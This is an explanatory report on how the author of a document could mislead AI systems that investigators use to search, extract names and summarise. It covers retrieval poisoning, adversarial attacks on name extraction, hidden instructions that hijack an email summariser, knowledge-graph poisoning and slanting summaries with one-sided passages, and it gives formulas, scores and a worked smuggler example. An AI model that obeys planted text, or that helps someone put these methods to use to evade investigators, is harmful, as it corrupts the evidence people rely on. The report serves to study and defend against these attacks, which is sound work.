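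The smuggler's claim that a relabelling corrected a clerical error is closer to the second kind. The email names the crates, gives an ordinary reason and refers to records that the model may not have. But the smuggler would not see the model's explanations, which shaped even the first attempts in *ALIBI*.

### Filling the list with other documents

A planted document can crowd out genuine ones without persuading the model, because a search program will return it if it matches the query well enough. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects genuine evidence. They took a collection of 5,183 scientific documents and, for each of 300 queries, planted five documents containing the query's exact words. The search program combined word matching with a measure of topic similarity.

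The planted documents made up only 0.1% of the collection, but the share of queries with any relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7%. When the researchers planted five documents for every query at once, the share fell to 41.0%, because documents meant for one query also appeared in the results for others. That took 1,500 documents, or 22% of the enlarged collection, which someone could feasibly plant on their own laptop.

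The first attack looks far worse when measured by nDCG@10, which falls from 0.465 to 0.183. The two measures differ because five planted documents at the top push every genuine result down, but push only those ranked sixth to tenth out of the top ten. An analyst who reads all ten results therefore loses less than the fall in nDCG@10 suggests. Evidence that already ranked near the cut-off is most at risk.

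In *CiteShade* (2026), a study of attacks on the sources that AI answers cite, a single planted document reached the top five in 97% of cases, in a collection of about 500 documents. The genuine evidence typically stayed in first place. A frank, detailed memo about the crates would probably keep its rank too, but an email that mentions them in passing is much easier to displace.

The attacker doesn't need to know the whole query. Sung and colleagues tested planted texts containing words chosen at random from the query. Among longer queries, using two words, about a fifth of the query's meaningful words, put at least one planted text in the top ten 39.5% of the time, and using four did so 89.5% of the time. A smuggler who expects questions about crates, machine parts and a particular port might guess four such words. However, these tests covered only the search stage, and a language model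 that reranks the results might discard texts that merely repeat the question.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested one planted document per query and found that success declined overall as the collection grew, because each planted text faced more competition. An agency with hundreds of millions of messages therefore has some protection against a few planted files, though less if it searches one suspect's mailbox separately.

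A larger volume of material also makes attacks harder to find, even when nobody plants anything. With ten times as many people and events in Canale's simulation, the share of attacks that one detection system found within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. The attacks were no harder to recognise individually, but each had to compete with ten times as much innocent activity for the same amount of attention. Space in a summary is limited too, so one-sided passages can crowd out others.

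Harmful content can also be crowded out within a single file. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that AI models detected only 12% to 18% of malicious programs in files over 3 megabytes, whatever the comments in the files said. Some files were too long for the model to read in full. In others, the model apparently paid too little attention to a few harmful lines among thousands of ordinary ones. Misleading comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of the file, which reduced detection to 53%. A suspect could similarly bury a paragraph in a 900-page freight manual without writing anything false. Cloudflare sells security products, so an independent test would be useful, but the problem with long files is plausible.

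### Hiding a document from an unknown query

An author can also make a document harder to find, which studies of promotion have largely not tested. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to do this. The attacker can add a little text to a document but doesn't know the query, the other documents or the search model.

Many search systems turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the query. The attack uses a substitute model, g, that the attacker can run at home. A language model first proposes questions that the document might answer. A program then looks for added text that makes the altered document, d′, a poor match even for the closest question, q:

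minimise over d′: max over q of sim(g(d′), g(q))

Here sim measures how close two embeddings are. The program alternates between changing the added text to move the document away from the questions and rewriting the questions to bring them close to it again. This keeps the attack from working only against the first few questions it tried.

Different models tend to place texts on the same topic close together, so added text that moves a document out of its topic on one good model will probably do the same on an unknown one. Li, Cao and colleagues report that the same added text worked across the several search models they tested.

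This attack fits a suspect's position better than most attacks on ranking because it requires no feedback and no guess at the exact query. But the program can produce unreadable text, so anyone who opens the document would probably notice the addition. The attack also doesn't stop investigators from finding the file by another route, such as a list of everything sent to a certain address.

### One attempt and years to prepare

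A suspect gets no feedback, so it matters how well a text written for one model works on another. Canale took 227 cover stories written against Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 and tested them on two versions of a small model trained for triage. One version closed 28% of cases without a planted story and 36% to 40% with one. The other, which was trained further, closed 15% without a story and 13% to 21% with one. Stories written for one model therefore gave a modest advantage on another, and sometimes none.

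A suspect could make up for some of this by practising on a copy of the investigators' software, but Breitinger and colleagues point out that the prompts probably change with each release. They add that a suspect who doesn't know which product the investigators use needs text that works on several.

Having only one attempt matters more if several documents reveal the same fact. Gemini 4 closed 4 of its 28 cases without planted text and another 4 after one cover story, or 29% in total. If three emails each had a 29% chance of dismissal, independently of one another, the chance of losing all three would be:

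0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.02

An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once, but a suspect with three incriminating emails must get all three dismissed. The same need to suppress every item protected attacks from being erased in Canale's full system, where fixed rules also limited what the model could close.

But the emails may not be independent, because a smuggler can spend years giving everyone the same innocent explanation. A model that accepts it in one email will be more likely to accept it in the next. The smuggler also has time to forge supporting documents, whereas an intruder who writes a cover story into a command line has a few minutes and perhaps a hundred characters.

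A suspect who controls a mailbox can also crowd out incriminating messages by keeping thousands of genuine ones about lawful machine parts, all of which match an investigator's question. This requires no false statements and no guess about which model will read the mailbox. Keeping the messages takes little effort, and an honest freight company's mailbox would contain similar ones.

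## Altering extracted names, dates and places

A document that passes triage can still mislead investigators if the model records its contents incorrectly in a database, because later searches and charts use the database record instead of the document.

### Five kinds of error

To extract a name, a model has to find the mention, decide where it begins and ends, and give it a type such as person or place. It then links the mention to an existing entry in the database or creates a new one. Any of these steps can fail, and even if they all succeed, false information in the document will carry over into the record.

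Suppose the shipping manager's email names the consignee as Corvane Marine. The crates really left on 14 March.

| Error | Resulting record |
|---|---|
| Missed mention | No consignee |
| Wrong boundary | "Marine" as the consignee's full name |
| Wrong type | Corvane Marine as a ship |
| Wrong link | The entry for Corvale Marine, an unrelated firm |
| False value copied faithfully | 4 March, because the manager wrote a false date |

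The first four are the model's mistakes, and an analyst can correct them by opening the email. In the fifth, the model correctly extracted a deliberately false date, so the analyst would find the same date in the email, and a better model would copy it just as accurately. The analyst would need another source, such as the port's log, to expose it.

A language model can also return a value that isn't in the document, because it writes its answer as new text instead of labelling existing words as older extraction models do. In *Large Language Models for Simultaneous Named Entity Extraction and Spelling Correction* (2024), a model still gave the right shop name for a receipt after the researchers had deleted the name from the text. When other characters were damaged, it restored all of them except a final digit, which it wrote as 2 instead of 4. This kind of guessing is useful for reading a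 smudged receipt, but it is dangerous when the value is a phone number.

### Attacks on earlier extraction models

Most deliberate attacks on name extraction date from before general-purpose language models took over the task. They target models such as BERT, which researchers train to label each word as the start of a name, the continuation of one, or neither. The usual score combines precision, the share of returned names that are right, with recall, the share of real names that the model finds:

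F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the names in a standard collection of texts with others of the same kind, such as Bari for Beijing, and changed some of the surrounding words. The best model's F1 fell from 92.4 to 58.5. Changing only the names cut it to 63.4, while changing only the surrounding words cut it to 87.2, so the model apparently relied more on names it had memorised than on the sentence. The model gave 14.3% of the names the wrong type, up from 4.5%, and missed 10.8%, up from 7.1%. For everything except people's names, the researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only replacements that the models failed to recognise in isolation. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, partly funded the work.

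A more targeted attack can do a lot of damage without touching the names. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, had a program delete each surrounding word in turn to find the ones the model relied on most:

importance of a word = score of the correct label with the word − score without it

If deleting a word produced a wrong label, the program raised that word's importance further. It then replaced the most important words with synonyms until the label changed. Of the names that the model had labelled correctly, 20.2% to 45.0% were then labelled completely wrong and another 29.3% to 53.3% partly wrong, depending on the model and the texts. On general texts, changing one word was enough in more than three-quarters of cases. In one example, changing "bought" to "purchased" made the model shorten "Republic of China" to "China", which would attribute a purchase by Taiwan to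 Beijing.

*Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) compared ways of choosing which words to change, such as "rackets", which helps a model recognise that "Wilson" is a company. Changing five words in a sentence cut F1 by about 10% to 20%. The attacks were less effective on short, misspelt online posts, where the model couldn't rely much on context. A smuggler's chat messages may therefore be harder to attack this way than a formal report.

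Adding a single word can also change which names a model extracts. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, inserted a second copy of the first or last word of a name elsewhere in the sentence. An extra "Fischer" at the start of one sentence stopped the model from recognising Paul Fischer as a person. The attack succeeded on 55% to 73% of English sentences and 85% to 93% of Chinese ones. But the program could try many positions for the extra word, and these rates include cases where only the label of the inserted word was inconsistent. In the larger English collection, only 15% to 22% of the names could be used to change the labels of other words.

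Dirkson and colleagues, like Yang, Wu and Zhao, chose their changes by watching how the model responded, which a suspect usually can't do. Most of the selection methods that Chen, Neves and Solorio compared don't need this feedback, because they pick words at random or by grammatical role. The results may still matter to agencies that use these older models for their speed and low cost.

### What general-purpose models miss

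Few experiments have directly tested attacks on name extraction by large language models. The closest evidence comes mostly from privacy research, where a model finds names so that a program can remove them. A missed name in an investigation leaves someone out, rather than exposing them as it does in privacy work.

Even with no attacker, untidy text causes many errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with older tools on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones. Qwen handled typing errors much better than spaCy, a widely used extraction program, with an F1 of 0.869 against 0.522. But across the messy texts it found only 78% of people's names, against spaCy's 95%, and its recall for places fell to 47%, from 94% on tidy texts. It sometimes included a town in the street address, so a search of the place field would miss it. It still extracted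 almost all dates of birth, which have a more regular format. Many of the place names were computer-generated, such as "Kellieborough", so real towns might be easier to extract.

A suspect could also choose an alias that a model is likely to misread. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tests over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium, each in five short passages that would make sense for either meaning. One passage mentions traces of "Adomite" at a work site, and models took this real surname for a substance, probably because adamite is a mineral. Recall for the ambiguous names was 20% to 40% lower than for common American first names across 12 models, including GPT-5. Newer models generally did better, but even the strongest missed or misclassified up to 20%.

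Some passages contained both an ambiguous name and an instruction meant for another model, such as a request to keep a term unchanged. Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyses conversations while removing personal details, was up to four times as likely to leave in the ambiguous names in these passages. It may have recognised some of the names and kept them because of the instruction, so the result does not separate following the instruction from failing to recognise a name.

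*FLUKE* (2025), a test of how models handle changes in language, found that names from outside the English-speaking world were usually easier for models to recognise. But almost all the models it tested relied heavily on capital letters, so someone who types everything in lower case may unintentionally make their own name harder to extract.

Homoglyphs can also disguise a name. *Data interference* (2025) describes them as characters that look the same, or nearly so, but have different computer codes. If a smuggler writes "Corvane" with a Cyrillic "а", the name looks normal on screen, but an exact search for the Latin spelling fails, and the database may list the firm twice. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models cope with many such substitutions but not all. That test used exam questions, so it doesn't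 show how often a model would extract a disguised name incorrectly. Standard Unicode normalisation, which converts some equivalent characters to a common form, wouldn't change the Cyrillic letter.

### False values from planted text

An attacker who puts false information in a document doesn't need to confuse the model about names. But the clearest measured example is a hijack, because it also includes an instruction. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, 2026), a report from the security company Forcepoint, compared a normal invoice email with one that looked almost the same but contained hidden text. The hidden text gave a different amount and date, and told the model not to mention it.

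A summariser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 processed each email ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and a false date of 3 September. None mentioned the person named in the visible text or the real deadline of 21 August. All ten summaries of the normal email were correct on these points. The system had no defences, and Gibney had set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs are close to one result repeated. The test can't separate the effect of the false facts from that of the instruction.

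Hidden false facts may change a model's output even without a hidden command. In *Stealth Content Injection in LLMs* (2026), the security firm Sabr Research hid fabricated forensic details, but no command, in a legal memo, and the same model's assessment of the case changed. This was a single example with no reported success rate, so it shows only that the effect can occur.

Breitinger and colleagues showed that a planted note could make a model deny that photographs labelled as rhinoceroses existed. They put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a text file posing as the report of an automated picture classifier. The file identified the animals as triceratops and included an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label. When an examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, gemma-4-12b, a small open model, answered no.

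The model cited the note in its answer and repeated the note's reasoning, so an attentive examiner could have found the problem. The reported result comes from one run, and because the note contained both a claim and an instruction, we can't tell which affected the answer. The model also couldn't see the photographs, because the software connecting it to the evidence passed on every file as text. When given the images, it reported that the note contradicted them. In wider testing, the attack also worked on two other open models, but such notes generally misled larger models less often, and some models never opened the file.

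A suspect can falsify an extracted location without planting instructions for the model. If the suspect edits the GPS coordinates stored in a photograph of a warehouse, an extraction program will copy them accurately and a map will show the warehouse in the wrong city. A text-only model can't detect that the coordinates contradict the picture. Breitinger and colleagues give such a contradiction as an example but did not test it.

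### Poisoning a knowledge graph

The most direct recent evidence on altered extraction comes from work on knowledge graphs, which store people, places and other entities as points and the relations between them as links. In GraphRAG systems, a language model extracts a small graph from each passage, and a program merges these graphs. The system then groups closely connected entities, and a model summarises each group. Later answers draw on the merged graph and the summaries, so one extraction error can affect many answers.

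Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested one attack that plants false content and another that causes extraction errors. For the first, a program chooses which group of entities to attack by scoring its vulnerability:

V = (1 + D) × (1 + B) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many direct links the target has within the group, B measures how often the target lies on the shortest path between other entities, and L is the length of the group's summary. The score is highest for a well-connected person in a group with a short summary. A language model then rewrites a few related passages, subtly changing their facts or tone. Across three documents, about 91% of the targeted questions received the answer the attacker wanted. In one text of 94,496 words, the attack required changing 155 words on average and as few as 48.

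The second attack keeps the meaning of each sentence but makes it harder to tell who the sentence is about. If a vague phrase replaces "he", for example, the system may store one man as two people. In a 134,072-word article about the war in Ukraine, changing 60 words left only 28% of the original links in the graph. Accuracy in answering questions fell from 95% to 50%, while ordinary synonym changes lowered it only to 85%. *FLUKE* points to the same weakness, since the models it tested often lost track of who a pronoun referred to when a sentence's structure changed.

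Some of the damage to the graph may be normal variation. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) notes that language models can give the same entity different identifiers even without interference. The accuracy figures are also based on only 20 to 30 questions per document. Still, the three detectors that Wen and colleagues tried were nearly useless, with F1 scores of at most 0.13 out of 1.

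Adding a false document works less well against GraphRAG than against ordinary RAG. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphRAG under Fire* that a simple attack that plants wrong answers succeeded on 97% of cybersecurity questions with ordinary RAG but 68% with GraphRAG. GraphRAG's extraction step discards some of the planted text, and its search favours entities with many links. But an attacker who plants a false relation can corrupt the answer to every question that depends on it. For example, a false statement about which technique the Stuxnet malware uses can spoil answers about both detecting and stopping it. This method succeeded up to 98% of the time.

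An invented history can make a false fact fit in better. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested texts that start with a made-up earlier situation, move to a true fact and end with the false one, so that the false fact looks like the latest update. When GraphRAG searched for specific entities, the attack succeeded on an average of 72% of questions, against 54% for the best earlier method. When it searched summaries of whole groups of entities, success fell to 32%. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the documents made almost no difference, because the texts contained none. Planted instructions tend to disappear when the system builds the graph, since they contain no meaningful entities or relations to extract.

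A smuggler could use a simpler version of this method by sending an email saying that Corvane Marine handled the firm's freight until January, when another company took over. An analyst who asks the model who handles the freight now would probably get the other company's name.

A suspect may find it harder to insert one exact value into a record than to disrupt the correct one. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), an attack through the graph disrupted about half of the targeted answers. But among 143 targets that the researchers also attacked through ordinary text, the graph attack produced the attacker's value in only 22, while the text attack did so in 31. The researchers also found no clear advantage in attacking entities that several targets shared.

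These systems can also add false links on their own. *TACTIC-KG* (2026), a paper on graphs built from cyberattack reports, warns that many systems favour well-connected graphs and may invent a relation to fill a gap. Fake reports can enter through normal channels. In an experiment described in the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), GPT-2, an early language model, wrote false threat reports, and an extraction system stored their contents as genuine.

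### One false link in a chart of contacts

The investigators' system now has to decide whether Corvane Marine, the consignee in the email, is the same firm as Corvale Marine, an innocent boatyard. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a system that collects reports on threats to AI tools, shows how such a decision can work. It first looks for an exact match, then breaks each name into overlapping groups of three characters and compares the two sets, A and B:

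J = groups in both A and B / groups in A or B

The two company names share 9 of 15 groups, counting the space as a character, so J is 0.60. When J is between 0.50 and 0.75, the system uses a language model to judge whether the names mean the same thing. A smuggler could encourage a wrong answer by occasionally writing "Corvale" in emails about Corvane, as if by mistake. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) points out that cautious merging can split one entity into several, so a stricter rule would help a smuggler who uses several aliases.

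Suppose the system merges the firms. Its records contain these links:

| Source | Extracted link |
|---|---|
| Manager's email | The manager sends crates to Corvane Marine |
| Payroll list | Corvale Marine employs Ines Dahl |
| Phone log | Ines Dahl calls Tomas Reyk |

Each row is correct, but the chart now shows a path from the manager to Reyk. An analyst searching for the consignee's employees finds Dahl. Another, looking for people within two steps of the manager, also finds Dahl, and a search of Dahl's calls leads to Reyk. The answers seem to support each other, although they all depend on the same merge. If Corvale has 40 employees and customers in the database, the merge places all 40 within two steps of the manager.

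A false date can do similar harm even when it is extracted correctly. Suppose the manager writes 4 March instead of 14 March, and phone records show one driver at the port on the 4th and another there on the 14th. A program that connects people with events at the same place on the same day will link the first driver to the crates and leave out the second. Anyone who later asks who was present, or whom that person called, will get an answer about the wrong driver.

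An analyst can find the bad merge by comparing the spellings in the email and the payroll list. The false date matches the email exactly, so finding it requires the port's log. Correcting the database will fix later queries, but the first driver's name will remain in charts and reports that analysts have already exported.

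## Shifting what a summary emphasises

A summary can mislead an analyst even if every name and date in it is correct. To fit thirty documents into a few paragraphs, a model has to choose what to put first, what to mention only briefly and what to leave out. A document's author can influence those choices without making the model state anything false.

### Changes that nobody intended

Models alter emphasis even when nobody is trying to influence them. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's class differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases, which the researchers call a change of framing.

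Framing here means only tone, so a summary that moved the shipping manager's crates to its last sentence but stayed neutral would not count. An error by GPT-4o-mini on a borderline text would also be counted as framing. The figure is an average over four models and two collections. It falls to about 19% without Phi-3-mini, a small model with a rate of 34.5% on the reviews.

Most of the changes were mild. Among the interviews, negative sources got neutral summaries in 9% to 13% of cases and neutral sources got negative summaries in 7% to 9%, while complete reversals occurred in less than 1%. The shift from negative to neutral is the greater risk for investigators, because a summary could reduce a worried email about the crates to a neutral remark about relabelling.

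Alessa and colleagues tested for the effect of position by dividing each source into thirds and measuring how similar each third was to the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was more similar to the opening third than to the middle third by over 0.05, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Some of this emphasis on the opening is reasonable, since interviews and reviews often state their subject at the start. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and no source exceeded 4,000 tokens, so these rates may not hold for current models reading long files.

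### Order and competition

Researchers call the preference for openings lead bias. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) tried to exploit it in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*. In their scenario, an attacker publishes false news and wants a fact-checking service's summary to leave it out, so that nobody debunks it. A smuggler has a similar aim, whereas most attacks try to get something included.

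Thota and Nilizadeh tested an attack that alters the first two or three sentences of the first document in a set. A program finds words that are distinctive of those sentences and also appear in the model's normal summary, then changes them. They tried eleven kinds of change. Some swapped a letter or substituted a look-alike character or a synonym. Others paraphrased a sentence or moved it to the end, and one moved the whole document to the end of the set. They tested three older summarisation models and three chatbots of the time, including GPT-3.5.

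An attack counted as successful when the altered sentences did not appear in the summary. This may overstate the effect, because an attack would also count as successful if the model corrected a misspelling and still reported the fact. The changes of order are the easiest for a smuggler to copy. For example, the manager could mention the crates in the ninth paragraph of an email that opens with freight rates. The order of the documents is harder to control because it usually depends on the ranking.

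A document also competes with whatever else the model reads. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, studied the short overviews that search engines place above their results. The model received 7 to 10 results for each of 90 product searches and chose three to cite. Smirnov ran every search seven times, varying the order, the prompt, the randomness or the model. If the model chose at random from seven results, the chance that a particular result appeared in all seven runs would be:

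(3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.003

At that rate, fewer than two of the 90 searches should contain such a result, but 48 did. Smirnov treats this as evidence of bias. It rules out random choice, but a model that consistently cites the most useful page is working as intended. Smirnov answers that most of the results were relevant, citing a search for gift cards in which the model always cited two shops and never cited a third.

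Smirnov then trained a small language model to rewrite one result's snippet, the few lines of text under its title. The rewriter received a reward when the overview model cited its snippet, and a smaller one for keeping the snippet short. Without the second reward, it wrote longer and longer snippets. Training failed when the rewriter was given only its own snippet, and succeeded once it was also given the competing ones. The third shop's rewritten snippet, which the overview model now cited, included selling points taken from its rivals. Smirnov concludes that the overview model's preferences are relative, so a text has to compare well with the competing texts rather than reach a fixed standard.

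The method worked on three small OpenAI models but failed on a fourth, GPT-5-mini, which gave more weight to web addresses than to snippets. The study also measured only which sources the model selected, not how an overview would then describe them. A smuggler would not know exactly which documents will appear beside the email about the crates, but knows the rest of the mailbox and so can guess the competing documents better than most web publishers can.

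### Invented evidence

An author can also make a claim look well supported. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Ghostwriter, in which a small model rewrites a misleading claim with invented statistics, case studies and careful academic phrasing. The researchers added the rewritten claim to another model's input and asked that model questions on the subject. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (contradicts the claim) to 10 (fully supports it).

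The attack raised average scores for the three main target models from between 1.1 and 3.6, depending on the subject, to between 5.5 and 9.8. Newer models did only somewhat better. In a smaller test with 33 claims, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.2 or 8.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus 7.0 or 8.5, depending on which model had rewritten the claims.

These scores measure more than covert manipulation, because the invented evidence came with an instruction to check whether the user's question was on the same subject and, if so, to begin the answer with the claim. The main tests also attached this text to the user's own question, where a suspect cannot write. When Yang and colleagues supplied the evidence as ordinary context, without the instruction, the effect was weaker because the models treated it as something to quote. A file on a seized laptop would be closer to this second case.

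It matters to an analyst whether a model attributes a claim to a source or states it as fact. Yang and colleagues compared Ghostwriter with two earlier methods of planting documents, using the same instruction for all three and 20 topics for each. The claim was attributed to an outside source in 70% and 55% of answers with the earlier methods, but in only 5% with Ghostwriter. Caveats appeared in 55% and 45% of answers with the earlier methods and 10% with Ghostwriter. An analyst who reads "the manager says a clerical error led to the relabelling" has a reason to doubt the explanation. If the summary leaves out "the manager says", the analyst can no longer tell that the explanation came from the suspect.

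### A score for one-sidedness

An analyst can expose invented statistics by looking them up, but that check would miss one-sided passages whose claims are true. *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) describes how to produce such passages and measure their effect.

For each question, the attacker has a language model write eight passages that take different views. An embedding model converts each passage d into its embedding, E(d), and a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction u along which the eight embeddings differ most. Wu and Saxena take this as the main axis of disagreement, and define a passage's polarization score as its position on that axis:

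PS(d) = u · E(d)

The dot means multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching number in u and adding up the products. If the axis captures the dispute, passages for and against stricter carbon rules score far apart, and a balanced passage scores in between.

The attacker picks the passage with the highest or lowest score, has the language model write ten more with the same stance and strength, and adds some or all of them to the database. The bias that results is the change in the answer's score:

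ΔPS = |PS(answer after injection) − PS(answer before injection)|

This procedure does not guarantee that the axis separates the two sides, because the eight passages could differ most in style or in which part of the subject they discuss. Wu and Saxena considered having people rank passages by stance, but wanted a measure a program could calculate. They report that in practice the axis does pick out the most contentious viewpoints.

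It is also uncertain whether every planted passage was true. The published prompt is an instruction to write a persuasive article and does not mention accuracy, although an automatic fact-checker found no more fault with the planted passages than with genuine ones.

### How far the answers moved

The main test used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages. For each question, the system retrieved five passages and gave them to a language model. Wu and Saxena planted one, five or ten passages at a time, all leaning the same way. The attacker did not know which embedding model the system used and scored passages with a different one.

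The table gives the shift in the answers as a percentage of the average score without an attack, ignoring its sign. Each cell has two figures, one for pushing answers towards each end of the axis.

| Passages planted | Planted passages among the five retrieved | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 79% / 100% | 67% / 92% | 40% / 36% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 132% / 179% | 125% / 203% | 115% / 185% |
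| 10 | 4.9 | 140% / 178% | 132% / 203% | 122% / 201% |

The average score without an attack was only 0.06 to 0.07, so a shift of 200% can mean that an answer has gone from leaning slightly one way (−0.06) to leaning slightly the other (+0.06). Random variation between answers is unlikely to explain much of the shift, because it fell to as little as 4% on the DeepSeek model when Wu and Saxena added their own filter, BiasDef.

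Planting five passages cut the measured share of relevant genuine pages from 0.64 to 0.06. Planting ten hardly changed anything further, because five had already taken nearly all the places. The attack therefore works mostly by displacing genuine passages. The planted passages were usually selected over them because a model had written each one to answer the question, while a Wikipedia page covers a broader subject. About three-quarters of the planted passages were both closer to the question and more extreme than any genuine passage.

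Once the passages were in place, the models did little to correct the imbalance, even though the prompt told them to think critically and form their own conclusion. With five planted passages, the average score of the retrieved text moved by 0.11 or 0.16, depending on the direction, and the DeepSeek model's answers moved by 0.08 or 0.12. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the slant therefore reached the reader. A prompt that asked for a summary of each source's view might have produced more cautious answers, but it could not have restored the missing pages.

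In the SearchGEO tests, repeating the same institutional page barely changed what models recommended. Wu and Saxena's passages, by contrast, expressed the same viewpoint in different words, and each took a place that another source could have had.

### Three passages out of five

Suppose an analyst asks whether the shipping manager knew that the crates held controlled machine parts. The system retrieves five true passages. The invented scores below are positive for passages that suggest the manager knew and negative for passages that suggest the manager did not.

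| Rank | Original passages | Score | After planting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager asked for the crates to be relabelled | +0.6 | The firm relabelled 40 other crates that year after clerical errors | −0.5 |
| 2 | A customs broker chose the product codes | −0.3 | A colleague usually filled in the export forms | −0.4 |
| 3 | The manager signed the export form | +0.5 | The manager had asked the broker to check the codes | −0.4 |
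| 4 | The manager attended a course on export controls | +0.4 | The manager asked for the crates to be relabelled | +0.6 |
| 5 | The manager handled 900 shipments that year | −0.2 | A customs broker chose the product codes | −0.3 |

The average score falls from +0.2 to −0.2, a shift of 200%. A fair summary of the first set would open with the relabelling, the signature and the course, then mention the broker and the heavy workload. A fair summary of the second set would describe a firm that often corrected its labels and left the paperwork to others, with one sentence on the manager's request.

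Both summaries contain only true statements. The analyst could check every sentence of the second against its source and find nothing wrong, because it only leaves out the signature and the course. The manager could have caused this without forging anything. Three routine emails, each plainly stating one of the new facts, would be enough if they matched the question better than the passages they replaced.

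### Why nearly closed questions resist

An attacker who sticks to the truth can use only the true statements that support their side. There are plenty on each side of the debate over whether governments should tighten carbon rules. If almost all the evidence points one way, an attacker arguing the other way will find few true statements to use, and even the most extreme true passage will be fairly mild.

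One of Wu and Saxena's examples concerns the safety of the HPV vaccine for adolescents. The planted passage reports that several parents noticed lasting fatigue in their children. The model's answer still describes the vaccine as generally safe, but now adds that some experts are concerned about long-term effects.

Results from a second collection of questions support the same conclusion. Wu and Saxena had a model expand factual questions into open-ended ones. For example, a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality became one about how nationality shaped their films. The percentage shifts were the largest in the study, up to 454%, but only because the answers had started so close to zero. The absolute shift with five planted passages was about 0.06, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 in the main test. This comparison is rough because each question has its own axis.

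The ratio of genuine to planted passages may also matter. In a third collection, made of Reddit discussions, genuine passages outnumbered planted ones by at least five to one, and the shift was only about 0.01.

### From the answer to the reader

Wu and Saxena measured changes in text and left the effect on readers to later work. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, tested both. Their attacker edits documents already in the database to sway the answers to a family of questions, such as everything a user might ask about binge-watching.

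The attack has two stages. A language model first lists the points that matter across all the questions and adds the missing ones to a document that already takes the desired side. It may replace words, rewrite sentences or add short phrases, as long as it changes no more than about a fifth of the text. A program then attaches a string of ten tokens, chosen with the help of an open ranking model to make the document match the questions better. The model's changes could pass for ordinary editing, but the string is closer to the optimised text that marketers use to raise products in a ranking.

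Gong and colleagues tested this on controversial topics from a debate website, with a system that retrieved three documents per question. Another model scored each answer 0 if it opposed the proposition, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was in favour. In the main test the average score changed by about 0.5, the researchers' headline result. But scores changed by 0.24 even without an attack, because the models do not answer the same way every time. The attack therefore accounts for about 0.25, the same change as if a quarter of the answers had moved one step, for example from neutral to in favour.

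Both stages contributed. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1, the full attack caused a net change of 0.37, the edits alone caused 0.10, and the string of tokens alone caused 0.12. A suspect who leaves out the string to make documents look natural would lose most of the effect. But Gong and colleagues deliberately started with the documents least relevant to the questions. Starting with the most relevant ones raised the net change to 0.44.

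In the test on people, 54 students asked a question-answering system about two topics and then gave their own opinions. Half used a system with altered documents. The table shows average opinions on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

| Topic | Direction of the attack | Unaltered system | Altered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | In favour | 0.45 | 0.61 |
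| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Each gap is about one point on the students' seven-point scale. With 27 people in each group, this result is only suggestive. If opinions within a group had a standard deviation of 0.3, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.08, roughly half of what Gong and colleagues found. Both gaps went in the intended direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The students had no professional duty to check sources, and the study compared only the groups' final opinions, so it does not show how any individual's opinion changed.

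An analyst who knows a case only through summaries has less to compare them with than a student who already has views about eating meat, though the analyst might be more careful.

### Whether questions about intent are open

None of these experiments used intelligence questions, so deciding whether the results apply to them requires some argument. The attack works on Wu and Saxena's questions because no reference work contains the accepted answer and many true passages support each side.

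"Which port did the crates go through?" has neither feature. The port's log settles it.

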